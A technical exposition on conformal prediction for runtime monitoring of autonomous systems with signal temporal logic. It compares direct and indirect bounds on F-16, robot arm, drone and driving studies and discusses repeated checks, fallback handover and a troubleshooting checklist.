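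Uneven weights also waste data. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

$$\frac{200^2}{40 \times 3^2 + 160 \times 0.5^2} = 100,$$

so the 200 drives give about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones.

In this example the ratios are known, but engineers normally have to estimate them. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each trajectory as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions and measure the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, first among the training runs and then among the deployment runs. The estimated ratio is the first distance divided by the second, all raised to the power $d$. In ten dimensions, an error of 20% in one distance changes the estimated ratio by a factor of about six, so Wang and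 colleagues cut off extreme values.

Their system classifies complete trajectories rather than monitoring them at runtime. It learns an STL formula that separates two classes, such as normal and anomalous operation of a ship's engine. Covariate shift is a natural assumption there, because whether a complete trajectory meets a formula does not depend on the weather or the location. A runtime monitor has only the beginning of a trajectory, and the rest can depend on conditions that the history does not show.

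The coverage guarantee that Wang and colleagues cite holds only for exact likelihood ratios, not for estimated and cut-off ones. Their formula for the threshold also omits the new run's own weight. When the weights are equal, this is the same as dropping the "+1" from the rank formula, so coverage can fall slightly below the target.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on ship data and on a robot that places blocks in a basket, the weighted and unweighted versions gave nearly identical results. They had first refined the formula on deployment data, and they suggest that this had already aligned the scores well. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well weighting works when the shift is large.

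### Adapting the bound from run to run

Online adaptation makes no assumption about how the runs change. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The monitor starts with a working failure probability $\delta_1$ and adjusts it after every run:

$$\delta_{j+1} = \delta_j + \gamma\,(\delta - e_j),$$

where $e_j$ is 1 if the bound failed in run $j$ and 0 if it held. The step size $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a failure lowers the working value by 0.0095, which widens the margin for the next run. A success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one failure.

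The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. Over $N$ runs, the working value changes by $\gamma$ times the difference between $N\delta$ and the number of failures. But it can never go far below 0 or above 1. At or below 0, the monitor uses an infinite margin, so the bound cannot fail and the value rises again. At or above 1, the monitor uses a bound that always fails, so the value falls. The total change therefore has a limit, and so does the difference between the actual share of failures and the target:

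$$\left|\frac{\text{number of failures}}{N} - \delta\right| \leq \frac{\max(\delta_1, 1-\delta_1)+\gamma}{\gamma N}.$$

With $\delta_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $96/N$, so the formula guarantees a failure share within one percentage point of the target only after 9,600 runs, although the actual share often gets that close much sooner. A larger step size reduces the number of runs needed but makes the margin change more from run to run.

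The guarantee holds for any sequence of runs, even one that an adversary chooses, but it covers only the average failure rate over a long sequence and gives no probability for the next run. On the first icy day, the bound may fail several times in a row before the margin is wide enough. A long period of wide margins can later bring the average back down, but the early failures may already have caused a crash.

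The method also depends on delayed feedback. The monitor can check a ten-second bound only after the ten seconds have passed, and it cannot adjust the margin for a new hazard until at least one bound has failed. Online adaptation is therefore safer if most cars stay well inside their lanes, because the monitor can then adjust the margin after a bound fails but before a car crosses the line.

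## Choosing between the direct and the indirect method

Engineers can build either monitor from the same predictor and recordings, but the two can give different results for the same car. In the lane example, of runs A and B, the direct method certifies only A and the indirect method certifies only B. In published tests, the direct bounds have mostly been tighter. How well this finding applies to another system depends on the version of the indirect method and on when the danger occurs during a run.

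| | Direct | Indirect, state level | Indirect, predicate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for the present run | the same $C$ for every run, unless scaled | depends on the step and on how steep $h$ is near the forecast | depends on the predicate and the step |
| Coverage of the robustness bound | close to $1-\delta$ | usually higher | usually higher |
| Fewest calibration runs for $\delta = 0.05$ | 19 | 19 with one score per run, $20H - 1$ if $\delta$ is split among the steps | 19 |
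| Work during a check | one robustness evaluation and one subtraction | one worst-case search per predicate and step | one subtraction per predicate and step |
| After a change of specification | compute a new $C$ | keep the radii | recalibrate only if there are new predicates |
| Information when the monitor refuses a certificate | one number | a bound for every predicate and step | a bound for every predicate and step |

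### The F-16 study

Lindemann and colleagues ran both methods on a simulated F-16 in 2022–23. Each flight began with a random altitude, airspeed, attitude and rate of rotation, and the aircraft had to avoid hitting the ground. Its controller was conventional, with a state machine that chose the phases of the manoeuvre and feedback loops that followed the resulting reference. Only the predictor was a neural network. They trained it on 1,520 flights and used another 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. At step 230, or 2.3 seconds into the flight, the monitor had to bound how far the aircraft would stay above 750 metres over the next 200 steps, with $\delta = 0.05$.

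The direct bound held in 96 of the 100 test flights, which is close to the expected number. Conformal coverage also has an upper limit, which the survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives as $1 - \delta + 1/(K+1)$, provided the scores have a continuous joint distribution. With 5,680 calibration flights, the average coverage must therefore lie between 95% and 95.02%, and the number of successes in 100 test flights typically differs from 95 by about two.

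The indirect bounds were visibly lower. Lindemann and colleagues plotted this comparison for the 100 test flights but gave no average difference. According to its caption, the plot for the direct method shows the predicted robustness before $C$ is subtracted, so the plots make the gap look larger than it is.

Even so, the ranks lead us to expect a substantial gap. The direct method uses

$$p = \lceil 5681 \times 0.95 \rceil = 5397,$$

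which leaves 283 calibration scores above $C$. The indirect method of that study split $\delta$ among 200 steps, so the radius at each step was the largest of all 5,680 errors. No calibration flight exceeded any of the 200 radii. A new flight exceeds a given radius with probability 1/5,681, and it exceeds at least one of them with probability at most 200/5,681, or 3.5%. The true figure is probably much lower, since a flight with a very large error at one step tends to have very large errors at the neighbouring steps too.

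How many metres this costs depends on the tails of the error distribution. For a rough idea, suppose that every flight reaches its lowest point at the last step, and that the errors at each step follow a normal distribution around zero. In units of the standard deviation $\sigma$ at the last step, the margins would be:

| Method | Margin at the last step |
|---|---|
| Direct | $1.64\,\sigma$ |
| Indirect, one score per run | between $1.96\,\sigma$ and $3.7\,\sigma$ |
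| Indirect, $\delta$ split among the steps | about $3.8\,\sigma$ |

The middle row shows the later version by Zhao and colleagues, which uses the largest normalised error as the score. Its margin is $1.96\,\sigma$ if each flight's normalised errors are the same size at every step, and $3.7\,\sigma$ if the errors at the 200 steps are independent. Real errors lie between these two cases, so the later version would probably have narrowed the gap. It would not have closed it, because the state radius also allows for aircraft that fly higher than predicted.

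### Measuring conservativeness

In another test in the F-16 study, both monitors succeeded on 100 of 100 flights, since neither certified a flight in which the aircraft fell to 750 metres or lower. As in the car experiment, uncertified flights also count as successes, so these results don't measure how conservative either monitor is.

The average gap between the true robustness and the bound, in the units of the specification, directly measures how loose the bound is. If both methods use the same predictor, engineers can compare them without knowing the true robustness by comparing how much each subtracts from the predicted robustness. The direct method subtracts $C$, and the indirect method subtracts $\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - \bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0)$. In the lane example, the direct method subtracts 0.5 in both runs, and the indirect method subtracts 0.7 in run A and 0.2 in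 run B.

The average gap gives equal weight to runs that are far from a violation. For a monitor that hands control to a fallback controller, a more useful measure is the share of runs meeting the specification that it certifies. Suppose that 90 of 100 flights stay above 750 metres, and that one monitor certifies 81 of these and another certifies 54, with no wrong certificates. Both score 100 out of 100 on the implication test, but the first certifies 90% of the safe flights and the second only 60%, so the second would interrupt far more flights unnecessarily.

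Coverage is a weaker measure. The upper limit of $1-\delta+1/(K+1)$ on coverage applies to the direct bound but not to the indirect one, because the robustness bound can hold even when a state leaves its ball. Indirect coverage well above the target therefore shows that the bound has slack, but not how much. Coverage is 100% whether the bound is one metre or a thousand metres too low in every flight.

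### The Franka arm and the drones

In 2023–24, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated Franka robot arm that picked up a cube and carried it to a target. Besides the speed limit near the human inspector, the specification required the cube to come within 0.2 metres of the target at least once and within 0.9 metres of the inspector at least once. The arm used the simulator's built-in pick-and-place controller, which is not learned.

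The cube started at a random point in a square 0.2 metres wide. For the test runs, Zhao and colleagues moved this square by 1 centimetre in each direction, which produced a distribution shift. They left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the cube. The failure probability was $\delta = 0.2$. Each of the 50 repetitions used 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs.

The direct and indirect methods did not face the same task:

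| Method | Predicted steps | Allowed shift $\varepsilon$ | Rank among 1,500 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 516 | 0.051 | 1,278 |
| Indirect, one score per run (state or predicate level) | 13 | 0.076 | 1,315 |
| Indirect, $\delta$ split among the steps | 13 | none | 1,478 at every step |

Zhao and colleagues describe the indirect methods as more conservative than the direct one, and the coverage of the indirect bounds was above the 80% target. Some of the difference between the methods could come from the set-up, because Zhao and colleagues thinned out the recordings for the indirect methods to 25 time steps. Thinning can change even the true robustness of a run, because the lowest or highest value may fall between two samples.

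The indirect methods are easier to compare with one another, because they all predicted the same 13 steps. Both newer versions gave higher robustness bounds than the original, even though they corrected for the shift and the original did not. The original could not have corrected for it, because $\delta/13$ is about 0.015, well below the shift. Without the thinning, the original would have needed at least $516/0.2 - 1 = 2{,}579$ calibration runs even with no shift.

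The drone experiments that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025 are a fairer test because every method predicted the same 70 steps and allowed for the same shift. In the test with a specification for a single drone, the indirect methods were again more conservative than the direct one. The results for a five-drone swarm fit this pattern, since both indirect methods had 100% coverage while the direct one was closer to the 70% target.

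Of the two newer indirect versions, predicate-level calibration seems to be tighter. In the noisy-altitude example, its coverage was closer to the target than the state-level version's, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that it is less conservative.

### When the direct bound cannot be lower

These results suggest that the direct bound might always be the tighter one. Under the following conditions, we can prove that it is never lower:

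- The specification contains no "not" and depends only on future states.
- The indirect method uses one common radius $r$ for all steps.
- All predicate functions have the same Lipschitz constant $L$, and each of them falls by the full $L\,r$ somewhere in its ball.

The lane rule meets the first and the last condition, with $L = 1$. The proof compares the two margins on the same calibration runs:

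1. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the largest state error in calibration run $i$. The common radius $r$ is the $p$-th smallest of these values.
2. The indirect method lowers every predicate value by $L\,r$. Lowering all the inputs of a minimum or a maximum by the same amount lowers the result by that amount, so the indirect bound is $\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - L\,r$.
3. In calibration run $i$, no predicted predicate value is too high by more than $L\,S^{(i)}$. The predicted robustness cannot be too high by more than that either, so the direct score satisfies $R^{(i)} \leq L\,S^{(i)}$.
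4. This holds for every calibration run, so the $p$-th smallest direct score is at most $L$ times the $p$-th smallest state error. In other words, $C \leq L\,r$.

It follows that

$$\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - C \;\geq\; \rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - L\,r.$$

The inequality holds in every run, not just on average. In the lane example with a common radius of 0.7, run A has an indirect bound of −0.05 and a direct bound of 0.15, and run B has an indirect bound of −0.25 and a direct bound of −0.05.

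For predicate-level calibration with one common margin, the proof does not need the Lipschitz condition, because the score already measures the error in $h$. If engineers split $\delta$ among the steps and then use the largest radius at every step, $r$ can only grow, which widens the gap.

### How the order can reverse

The proof fails if the radii differ between steps. With the original radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the indirect bound for run B is 0.25, while the direct bound is still −0.05. If runs like A and runs like B were equally common, then on average the indirect method would subtract 0.45 and the direct method 0.5, so the indirect bound would be slightly tighter.

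For an "always" rule, engineers can tell in advance which runs might favour the indirect method. Let $\tau^*$ be the step with the lowest predicted $h$, and suppose again that $h$ falls by the full radius in each ball. The indirect bound is the smallest value of $h(\hat{x}_\tau) - r_\tau$ over all steps, so it cannot exceed the value at $\tau^*$:

$$\bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) \leq \rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - r_{\tau^*}.$$

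The indirect bound can therefore be higher only if $r_{\tau^*} < C$. Run B meets this condition because the radius at its worst step is 0.2, but Run A does not because its radius there is 0.7. In the F-16 study, a flight could meet the condition only if its lowest point came early enough that the largest of 5,680 errors at that step was smaller than $C$. This helps explain why the direct method did so well there.

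Observed states can also make the indirect method's bound the tighter one, even with a common radius. Suppose the lane rule also covers the current step and the car in run B has a cross-track error of 2.1, which gives $h = 0.15$. Let the common radius be 0.25 and let $C$ be 0.2. The indirect method uses the exact 0.15 for the current step and at least $0.45 - 0.25 = 0.20$ for the future, so its bound is 0.15. The direct method subtracts 0.2 from a predicted robustness of 0.15, which gives −0.05, even though that 0.15 comes from the current step, which the monitor has already measured.

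The repair is easy for "always" rules. Engineers calibrate the error bound $C$ on the future part alone, subtract it from the predicted robustness of that part, and take the smaller of the result and the observed robustness.

The third condition of the proof concerns the shape of $h$. Engineers can write the same rule with different formulas, and their choice can decide which method is tighter. The alternative formula for the lane, $5.0625 - c^2$, is nearly flat in the middle and steep near the lines. For a single future step with a radius of 0.7, the worst case lowers this function by 0.77 for a car with a predicted cross-track error of 0.2, and by 2.59 for a car with a predicted error of 1.5. If the direct method's $C$ for this function were 1.5, the indirect bound would be tighter for the car near the centre and the direct bound would be tighter for the car near the line. With $2.25 -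 |c|$, the indirect method subtracts 0.7 in both cases, and the direct bound is never looser.

### The missing test on learned controllers

None of these comparisons involved a learned controller. The F-16 and the robot arm used conventional controllers, and the drones followed a fixed flocking algorithm. Lindemann and colleagues tested the neural lane-keeping controllers in CARLA with only the direct method, because 200 calibration drives were too few for their indirect method.

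The guarantees hold for any kind of controller, but the tightness of the bounds depends on how the prediction errors are spread over steps and runs. A neural controller might steer smoothly in nearly all drives but react strangely to a camera image in a few, which would produce very large errors. A radius equal to the largest calibration error would grow with them, while a 95% quantile would hardly change as long as those drives made up well under 5% of the total. We therefore guess that the original indirect method would do even worse on learned controllers, and that the newer versions would be affected much less.

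A shortage of calibration data no longer has to prevent the experiment, because 200 drives are plenty for the newer versions and the step constants can come from the 700 training drives.

### When the specification changes

State-level radii cover all specifications on the same states at once, so the operator can choose a specification after seeing the forecast. Comparisons of tightness do not measure this advantage. In run A, the monitor cannot certify a lane limit of 2.25, but the operator can then try a limit of 2.35. The monitor can certify this limit because the largest cross-track error in any of the intervals is 2.3.

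The direct method must be recalibrated after most changes, and how long that takes depends on the rule. Recalibration takes about 23 seconds for the five-drone specification, which is acceptable before a flight but may be too slow during one. The lane rule needs only three subtractions and a minimum per run, so recalibration would be almost instantaneous if the recordings and forecasts are on board.

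Predicate-level margins fall between the two methods. They hold jointly for all calibrated predicates and steps, so engineers can keep the same margins when they combine those predicates into a new specification, as long as it doesn't use "not". For example, the robot arm's rule "far enough or slow enough" could become "far enough and slow enough". A new obstacle would need a new predicate and new scores.

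State-level radii need no recalibration, even for the obstacle, but they make the check slower. The drone specification has four predicates, so with 70 steps and five drones the check must search up to $4 \times 70 \times 5 = 1{,}400$ combinations.

Researchers are still studying reuse across specifications. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), for example, covers monitors that work from camera images and reports results for calibration by whole episodes and at random times.

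### Which method to use

The direct method is the natural choice if the specification is fixed and the monitor only has to decide whether to hand over to a fallback controller. It is also easier to implement correctly, since it needs no Lipschitz constants and no rewriting of negations. Its bounds are most reliably tighter than the indirect method's when danger tends to come late in the horizon, where state forecasts are least accurate.

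The indirect method is worth its extra margin if a person or a planner can do something more specific than hand over control. For example, a planner that can slow down or change course needs a prediction of which condition may fail and when. The indirect method also suits systems whose specifications change during operation. State-level calibration is best if new predicates may appear, and predicate-level calibration if the predicates are known and the check must be fast.

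Where tightness matters most, engineers should measure each method's tightness on their own system. With 200 recordings that the predictor has not seen, they could use 50 to estimate what share of the safe runs each method would certify, then calibrate the better method on the other 150. The margins from the first 50 need no guarantee because they are used only to choose the method. If engineers chose using the final calibration runs, they would tend to pick the method whose margin was too small by luck.

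An operator can also run both methods. The simplest way is to take the verdict from the direct method and consult the indirect method's entries only when the verdict is negative. The certificates then keep their failure probability of $\delta$. An operator who relies on the direct bound and all the entries in the same run should allow for a failure probability of up to $2\delta$, since either can fail.

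The monitor can also certify a run if *either* method does. The larger of the two bounds is guaranteed to hold only if both hold, so each method uses $\delta/2$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 calibration runs, the rank rises from 191 to 196. Suppose this raises the direct margin in the lane example from 0.5 to 0.55, and the radii from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.22, 0.44 and 0.77. The direct bound for run A is then 0.10, and the indirect bound for run B is 0.23. The monitor therefore certifies both runs, which neither method did alone.

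A third option avoids halving $\delta$ by calibrating the indirect bound itself. Engineers first fix the radii on separate runs. For each calibration run, they then subtract the true robustness from the indirect bound,

$$R^{(i)} = \bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}^{(i)}, \tau_0) - \rho^{\phi}(x^{(i)}, \tau_0),$$

and take the $p$-th smallest score as $C$. By the same proof as for the direct method, $\bar\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x}, \tau_0) - C$ is a valid lower bound. If the original bound was too cautious, $C$ is negative and the bound rises. With $C = -0.1$, for example, run A's bound goes from −0.05 to 0.05 and run B's from 0.25 to 0.35.

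This combination keeps the smaller margins at early steps and brings the average coverage back down to about 95%. However, the correction changes only the bound for the whole specification, not the entries for single predicates and steps, so in run A the operator would see a certificate next to an entry of −0.05 for step 3.

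## Running the monitor throughout an operation

The guarantees so far cover a single check at a time $t$ fixed before calibration. In operation, a monitor repeats the check, perhaps every second, and a failed bound at any check can cause harm. An alarm also changes the rest of the run, because the fallback controller takes over.

### What repeated checks cost

Suppose a monitor checks a drive 20 times, and each check has its own margin, calibrated with $\delta = 0.05$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the 20 bounds fails is at most $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, which is true of any probability. If each bound fails on 5% of drives, the actual probability can range from 5%, if the bounds all fail on the same drives, to 100%, if each drive has exactly one failed bound.

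As with the steps of the horizon, engineers could divide $\delta$ by 20, which takes at least 399 calibration runs, or give each run a single score. Let $R_t^{(i)}$ be the score of calibration run $i$ at check time $t$, and let $\alpha_t > 0$ be the typical size of errors at that time, taken from separate runs. The score of the whole run is its worst one,

$$S^{(i)} = \max_t \frac{R_t^{(i)}}{\alpha_t}.$$

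The monitor subtracts $C\alpha_t$ at each check, where $C$ is the $p$-th smallest of these scores. All bounds in a new run then hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee covers every check, so it still holds if the operator picks one after seeing them all.

A cheaper option is to draw one check time at random for each calibration run and use only the score at that time. The guarantee then covers one randomly chosen check in a new run:

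| Calibration for 20 checks, $\delta = 0.05$ | What it promises | Minimum $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each check separately | each bound fails in at most 5% of runs | 19 |
| Each check separately, with $\delta/20$ | at most 5% of runs contain a failed bound | 399 |
| Worst score in the run | at most 5% of runs contain a failed bound | 19 |
| Score at a random time | on average, at most 5% of checks fail | 19 |

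The random-time guarantee allows either one failed check in every drive or 20 failed checks in one drive out of 20. It also doesn't limit how often checks fail at particular moments, such as the entrance to a bend.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses worst scores over time for a robot that moves among other agents. But it calibrates each prediction horizon separately, so its margins for one and ten steps ahead may not both hold in the same run.

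The worst-score guarantee also requires a run in operation to be comparable to a calibration run. If engineers calibrate on one-minute drives, an eight-hour shift contains 480 such drives, and a 5% failure rate would mean that the bound fails in about 24 of them.

### A camera-based monitor with both kinds of calibration

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* compares the two kinds of calibration on the same system. Its monitor checks rules about the last few time steps instead of predicting the future, but it still has to estimate the relevant distances and speeds from images. The failure probability was 0.10.

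One dataset came from a simulated robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, with 1,000 episodes for calibration and 500 for testing. The other came from real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1,066 scenes for calibration and 567 for testing, each 8.8 seconds long. Even for the real traffic, the network received bird's-eye images that the researchers had drawn from the recorded data, so the test did not include the faults of a real camera.

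The paper describes two monitor designs. The rolling monitor estimates the current values of seven predicates at every step and stores them. It subtracts a margin from each stored value before it applies "always" or "eventually". The semantic-basis monitor estimates the results of these operators directly. Its network has 70 outputs, one for each combination of seven predicates, two operators and five window lengths, and the monitor subtracts the margin from each output.

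For the rule that the space in front stayed large enough over the current step and the 16 before it, the results were:

| Data and monitor | Margin, random time | Moments certified | Margin, whole episode | Moments certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad, rolling | 2.25 | 60.0% | 6.67 | 36.2% |
| Crossroad, semantic-basis | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |
| Waymo, rolling | 2.94 | 74.4% | 4.27 | 65.5% |
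| Waymo, semantic-basis | 1.91 | 85.5% | 8.78 | 40.7% |

The rule held at almost every moment, so an ideal monitor would have certified close to 100% of them. At the crossroad, the semantic-basis margin was ten times as wide when it covered whole episodes.

The rolling monitor's margin grows with window length under random-time calibration, because it has to cover the worst of 17 stored estimates. Under whole-episode calibration, the margin already covers the worst estimate in the episode, so window length doesn't affect it. According to the paper's text, the rolling monitor has the advantage on both datasets under whole-episode calibration, but the paper's figures support this only for Waymo. On the crossroad dataset, the semantic-basis margins are smaller for every rule in the table.

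Engineers need the true states of the calibration runs to compute the scores, so the test vehicle needs extra instruments even if the deployed one has only a camera. For a predictive monitor, engineers can compute the predicted robustness from camera estimates and the true robustness from these instruments. The direct method's margin then covers both camera and forecast errors.

### When the rules change during a run

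An operator may add a rule halfway through a drive because of something that has just happened. To prepare for this, engineers can score each episode by its largest scaled error over all 70 outputs and all times. The resulting bounds hold simultaneously for every rule that combines those outputs with "and" and "or", no matter when the operator adds it.

The margins in the table above are narrower than this because each covers only the outputs its own rule uses. As with the direct method, engineers can recompute the margin from stored errors when the rule changes. However, the guarantee then does not cover several rules at once, or a rule chosen because of what the monitor has just shown.

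Some conditions, such as a gripper holding an object, are hard to express in terms of measured quantities. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines predicates for these conditions using reference images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the predicate holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image.

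In one example from Kapoor and colleagues, the reference pictures show an object that the gripper has not grasped. The distances from these pictures at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The rule "always not grasped" therefore fails at the fourth step, with a robustness of about −0.02. They set such thresholds by conformal calibration. An operator can add a concept by supplying pictures, but the robustness is then a distance between embeddings, which has no direct meaning in metres or seconds.

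### Certified, predicted violation or undecided

The verdict is "certified" if the lower bound on robustness is above zero, and "predicted violation" if the upper bound, which comes from the negated specification, is below zero. Otherwise, it is "undecided".

Suppose the direct method's margin in the lane example is 0.5 downwards, as before, and a separate calibration gives 0.4 upwards. Run C is a new run whose forecast leaves the lane:

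| | Predicted robustness | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.05 | certified |
| Run B | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.85 | undecided |
| Run C | −0.80 | −1.30 | −0.40 | predicted violation |

If each margin has a failure probability of $\delta$, up to $2\delta$ of all runs can get a wrong verdict.

Engineers also have to decide whether the fallback takes over when the verdict is undecided. If it takes over whenever the run is not certified, at most a share $\delta$ of all runs violate the specification without an alarm, but there is no limit on false alarms. If it takes over only after a predicted violation, at most a share $\delta$ of all runs have a false alarm, but there is no limit on missed failures.

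Since $\delta$ is a share of *all* runs, a monitor can stay within it and still miss a large share of failures when failures are rare. One safety rule in the Waymo test held at 96% of moments. With random-time calibration, the semantic-basis monitor certified 85.0% of moments, and 1.5% of those certificates were wrong. Wrong certificates made up 1.3% of all moments, far below the permitted 10%, but the monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments. The rolling monitor certified 71.9% of moments, including 10.4% of the unsafe ones. Whole-episode calibration eliminated the wrong certificates in this test, but the share of certified moments fell to 52.0% for the semantic-basis monitor and 46.1% for the rolling monitor.

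Engineers can limit false alarms more directly by calibrating on successful runs alone. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its alarm threshold varies over the run because failure scores naturally change as a task proceeds. This calibration limits how often successful runs trigger an alarm but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A matching 5% limit on missed failures would require calibrating on at least 19 failed runs.

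A fallback can be worthwhile even if it takes over often. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for a power network hands over to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. At one setting, fallback use was 61.5%, and the handovers closed 88.0% of the gap in constraint cost.

### How far ahead a warning comes

A warning's lead time is the time between the alarm and the violation. A predictive monitor can't warn of a violation beyond its horizon, so with a one-second horizon, a fallback that needs two seconds to gain control will act too late. A longer horizon allows earlier warnings, but its wider margins leave more runs undecided.

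Lead time can also be misleading, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has the longest possible lead time. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar case. OpenVLA is a model that controls robots from images and instructions, and the test partly blocked its view. A warning began after two consecutive scores above the threshold and lasted three steps, followed by a five-step pause.

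When the robot carried out a dummy action during each warning, the lead times were 375 to 430 steps. But the monitor issued six to seven warnings per episode, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate failures from successes, was only 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Engineers should therefore report lead times together with the false alarm rate and the share of failures that came without a warning.

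### After the fallback takes over

Suppose engineers recorded the calibration runs with the learned controller alone and calibrated on the worst score in each run. In operation, the fallback takes over at the first check that does not certify the run. Until then, the car drives exactly as it would have without a monitor. The bounds up to that point therefore keep their guarantee, but only for what would have happened had the learned controller stayed in charge, not for the path the car takes under the fallback.

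For a rule such as "stay in the lane until the end of the drive", one useful claim survives. If a car leaves its lane before any handover, the learned controller was in charge throughout, and a certificate was wrong. This happens in at most a share $\delta$ of all drives. The remaining violations come after a handover. If 20% of drives have a handover and the fallback fails in 10% of those, the total violation rate is at most

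$$0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.07.$$

Engineers have to measure the 10% in situations where the fallback takes over, since these are harder than average. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), the safety benefit of such a fallback depends on the monitor's coverage, the switching delay, the fallback's ability and whether the parts can fail together. For example, fog could blind the monitor's camera and the fallback's camera at the same time.

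After a handover, engineers also can't observe whether the learned controller would have stayed in the lane. If they compute coverage only from drives without a handover, they leave out the drives in which the monitor raised an alarm. Online adaptation needs the true outcome of every run, so handovers are a problem for it too.

To get valid bounds for the whole system, engineers can calibrate in two stages:

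1. Record runs with the learned controller alone, in a simulator or with a safety driver, and use them to set the margin that triggers the fallback. Keep this margin fixed from then on.
2. Record new runs with the complete system, including the fallback and the rule for handing control back.
3. Calculate a second margin from the new runs and use it only for the bounds that the monitor reports.

The new runs are exchangeable with later ones because the trigger no longer changes. The predictor may forecast poorly after the fallback takes over, but this only widens the second margin.

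If engineers use the second margin as the new trigger, they change the system again, so the new runs are out of date. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues lists this coupling between controller and calibration as an open problem. Binny and Dixit study a robot that keeps a margin around other agents, which react to the robot. They recalibrate repeatedly until the margin stops changing.

Suppose the margin the robot needs is 0.3 plus half the margin it is using. Starting from zero, successive calibrations give 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching 0.6. Each margin below 0.6 is too small for the behaviour it causes. If the factor were 1.2, the margins would be 0.3, 0.66 and 1.09, and would keep growing. Binny and Dixit prove convergence when the corresponding factor is below 1. Their justification requires behaviour to change smoothly with the margin, so it does not carry over easily to a monitor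 that abruptly replaces one controller with another.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives a method with a safety guarantee for every round of updates. For example, a car starts with a margin around a pedestrian that is known to be wide enough. After each round of driving, the method calibrates the margin on the new recordings and enlarges it by the most that the next change in the car's plan could alter the pedestrian's path. Engineers must therefore know limits on how strongly the pedestrian reacts to the car, which are hard to establish for real people.

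### Monitors that use a known dynamics model

If engineers know a system's equations, a monitor can calculate which futures are possible instead of learning to predict the likely one. In *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems*, Han, Li and Yin (2025) compute in advance, for each time step, the set of states from which some sequence of control inputs can still meet the specification. At runtime, the monitor only checks whether the current state is in the set for that time step, and if it isn't, a violation is inevitable.

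One of their examples is a heated room. During a ten-minute period, whenever the temperature leaves the range from 20 to 25 °C, it must return within five minutes. With the heater fully on, a temperature of $x$ degrees becomes $0.86x + 4.4$ after one minute, and with the heater off it becomes $0.94x$. A room below about 7.1 °C can't warm up to 20 °C in five minutes, and one above about 34.1 °C can't cool down to 25 °C. If the room has already been too cold for three minutes, leaving only two, the lower limit rises to about 16 °C. The monitor can therefore report a violation before the deadline.

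Han and colleagues prove that their monitor has no false or missed alarms when the model is known and there are no random disturbances. They add that the advance computation remains difficult for strongly nonlinear systems over long horizons. A "feasible" verdict means only that *some* sequence of inputs would meet the specification. The learned controller may be about to choose a different one, so the verdict doesn't certify that the system will meet the specification. For example, a car heading for the edge of its lane is still rated feasible as long as any steering command could keep it in the lane.

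The two kinds of monitor therefore complement each other. The conformal bound covers the learned controller's probable behavior, and the feasible set shows when it is too late for even a perfect fallback to work. Where a good model exists, engineers can use the feasible set to decide how early the handover must happen.

### A checklist of failures and their signs

Engineers can keep testing the monitor during operation, because the true robustness becomes known once the horizon has passed. Yamaguchi and colleagues' software library can calculate it with this delay. With 200 calibration runs and $\delta = 0.05$, engineers should expect about five failed bounds in 100 runs. If nothing has changed, 11 or more bounds fail only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is a reason to investigate.

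| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The margin is infinite | The rank $p$ is larger than $K$, because $\delta$ is too small or divided among too many steps or checks | Use one score per run, or record more runs |
| The margin is finite although $p > K$ | The program replaces $p$ with $K$ and so loses the guarantee | Compare $p$ and $K$ directly |
| Errors are small in calibration but much larger in the first tests | The predictor trained on calibration runs, or on other parts of the same drives | Split the data again by whole runs and retrain |
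| Coverage falls over time | Conditions, the controller or the fallback's trigger have changed | Recalibrate on recent runs of the complete system |
| The monitor never certifies a run | The margin is larger than any robustness the system reaches, often because of a long horizon or a few extreme runs | Compare $C$ with the predicted robustness of the calibration runs |
| The monitor certifies every run | The rule has an "if" condition that never occurs | Count how often the condition was met |
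| Alarms come too late | The horizon is shorter than the time the check and the handover take | Measure both times on the deployed hardware |

The margin formula in the vision-based monitor replaces $p$ with $K$ in this way. The replacement made no difference with 1,000 calibration episodes and a failure probability of 0.10, but with only five episodes the same code would give a finite but invalid margin.
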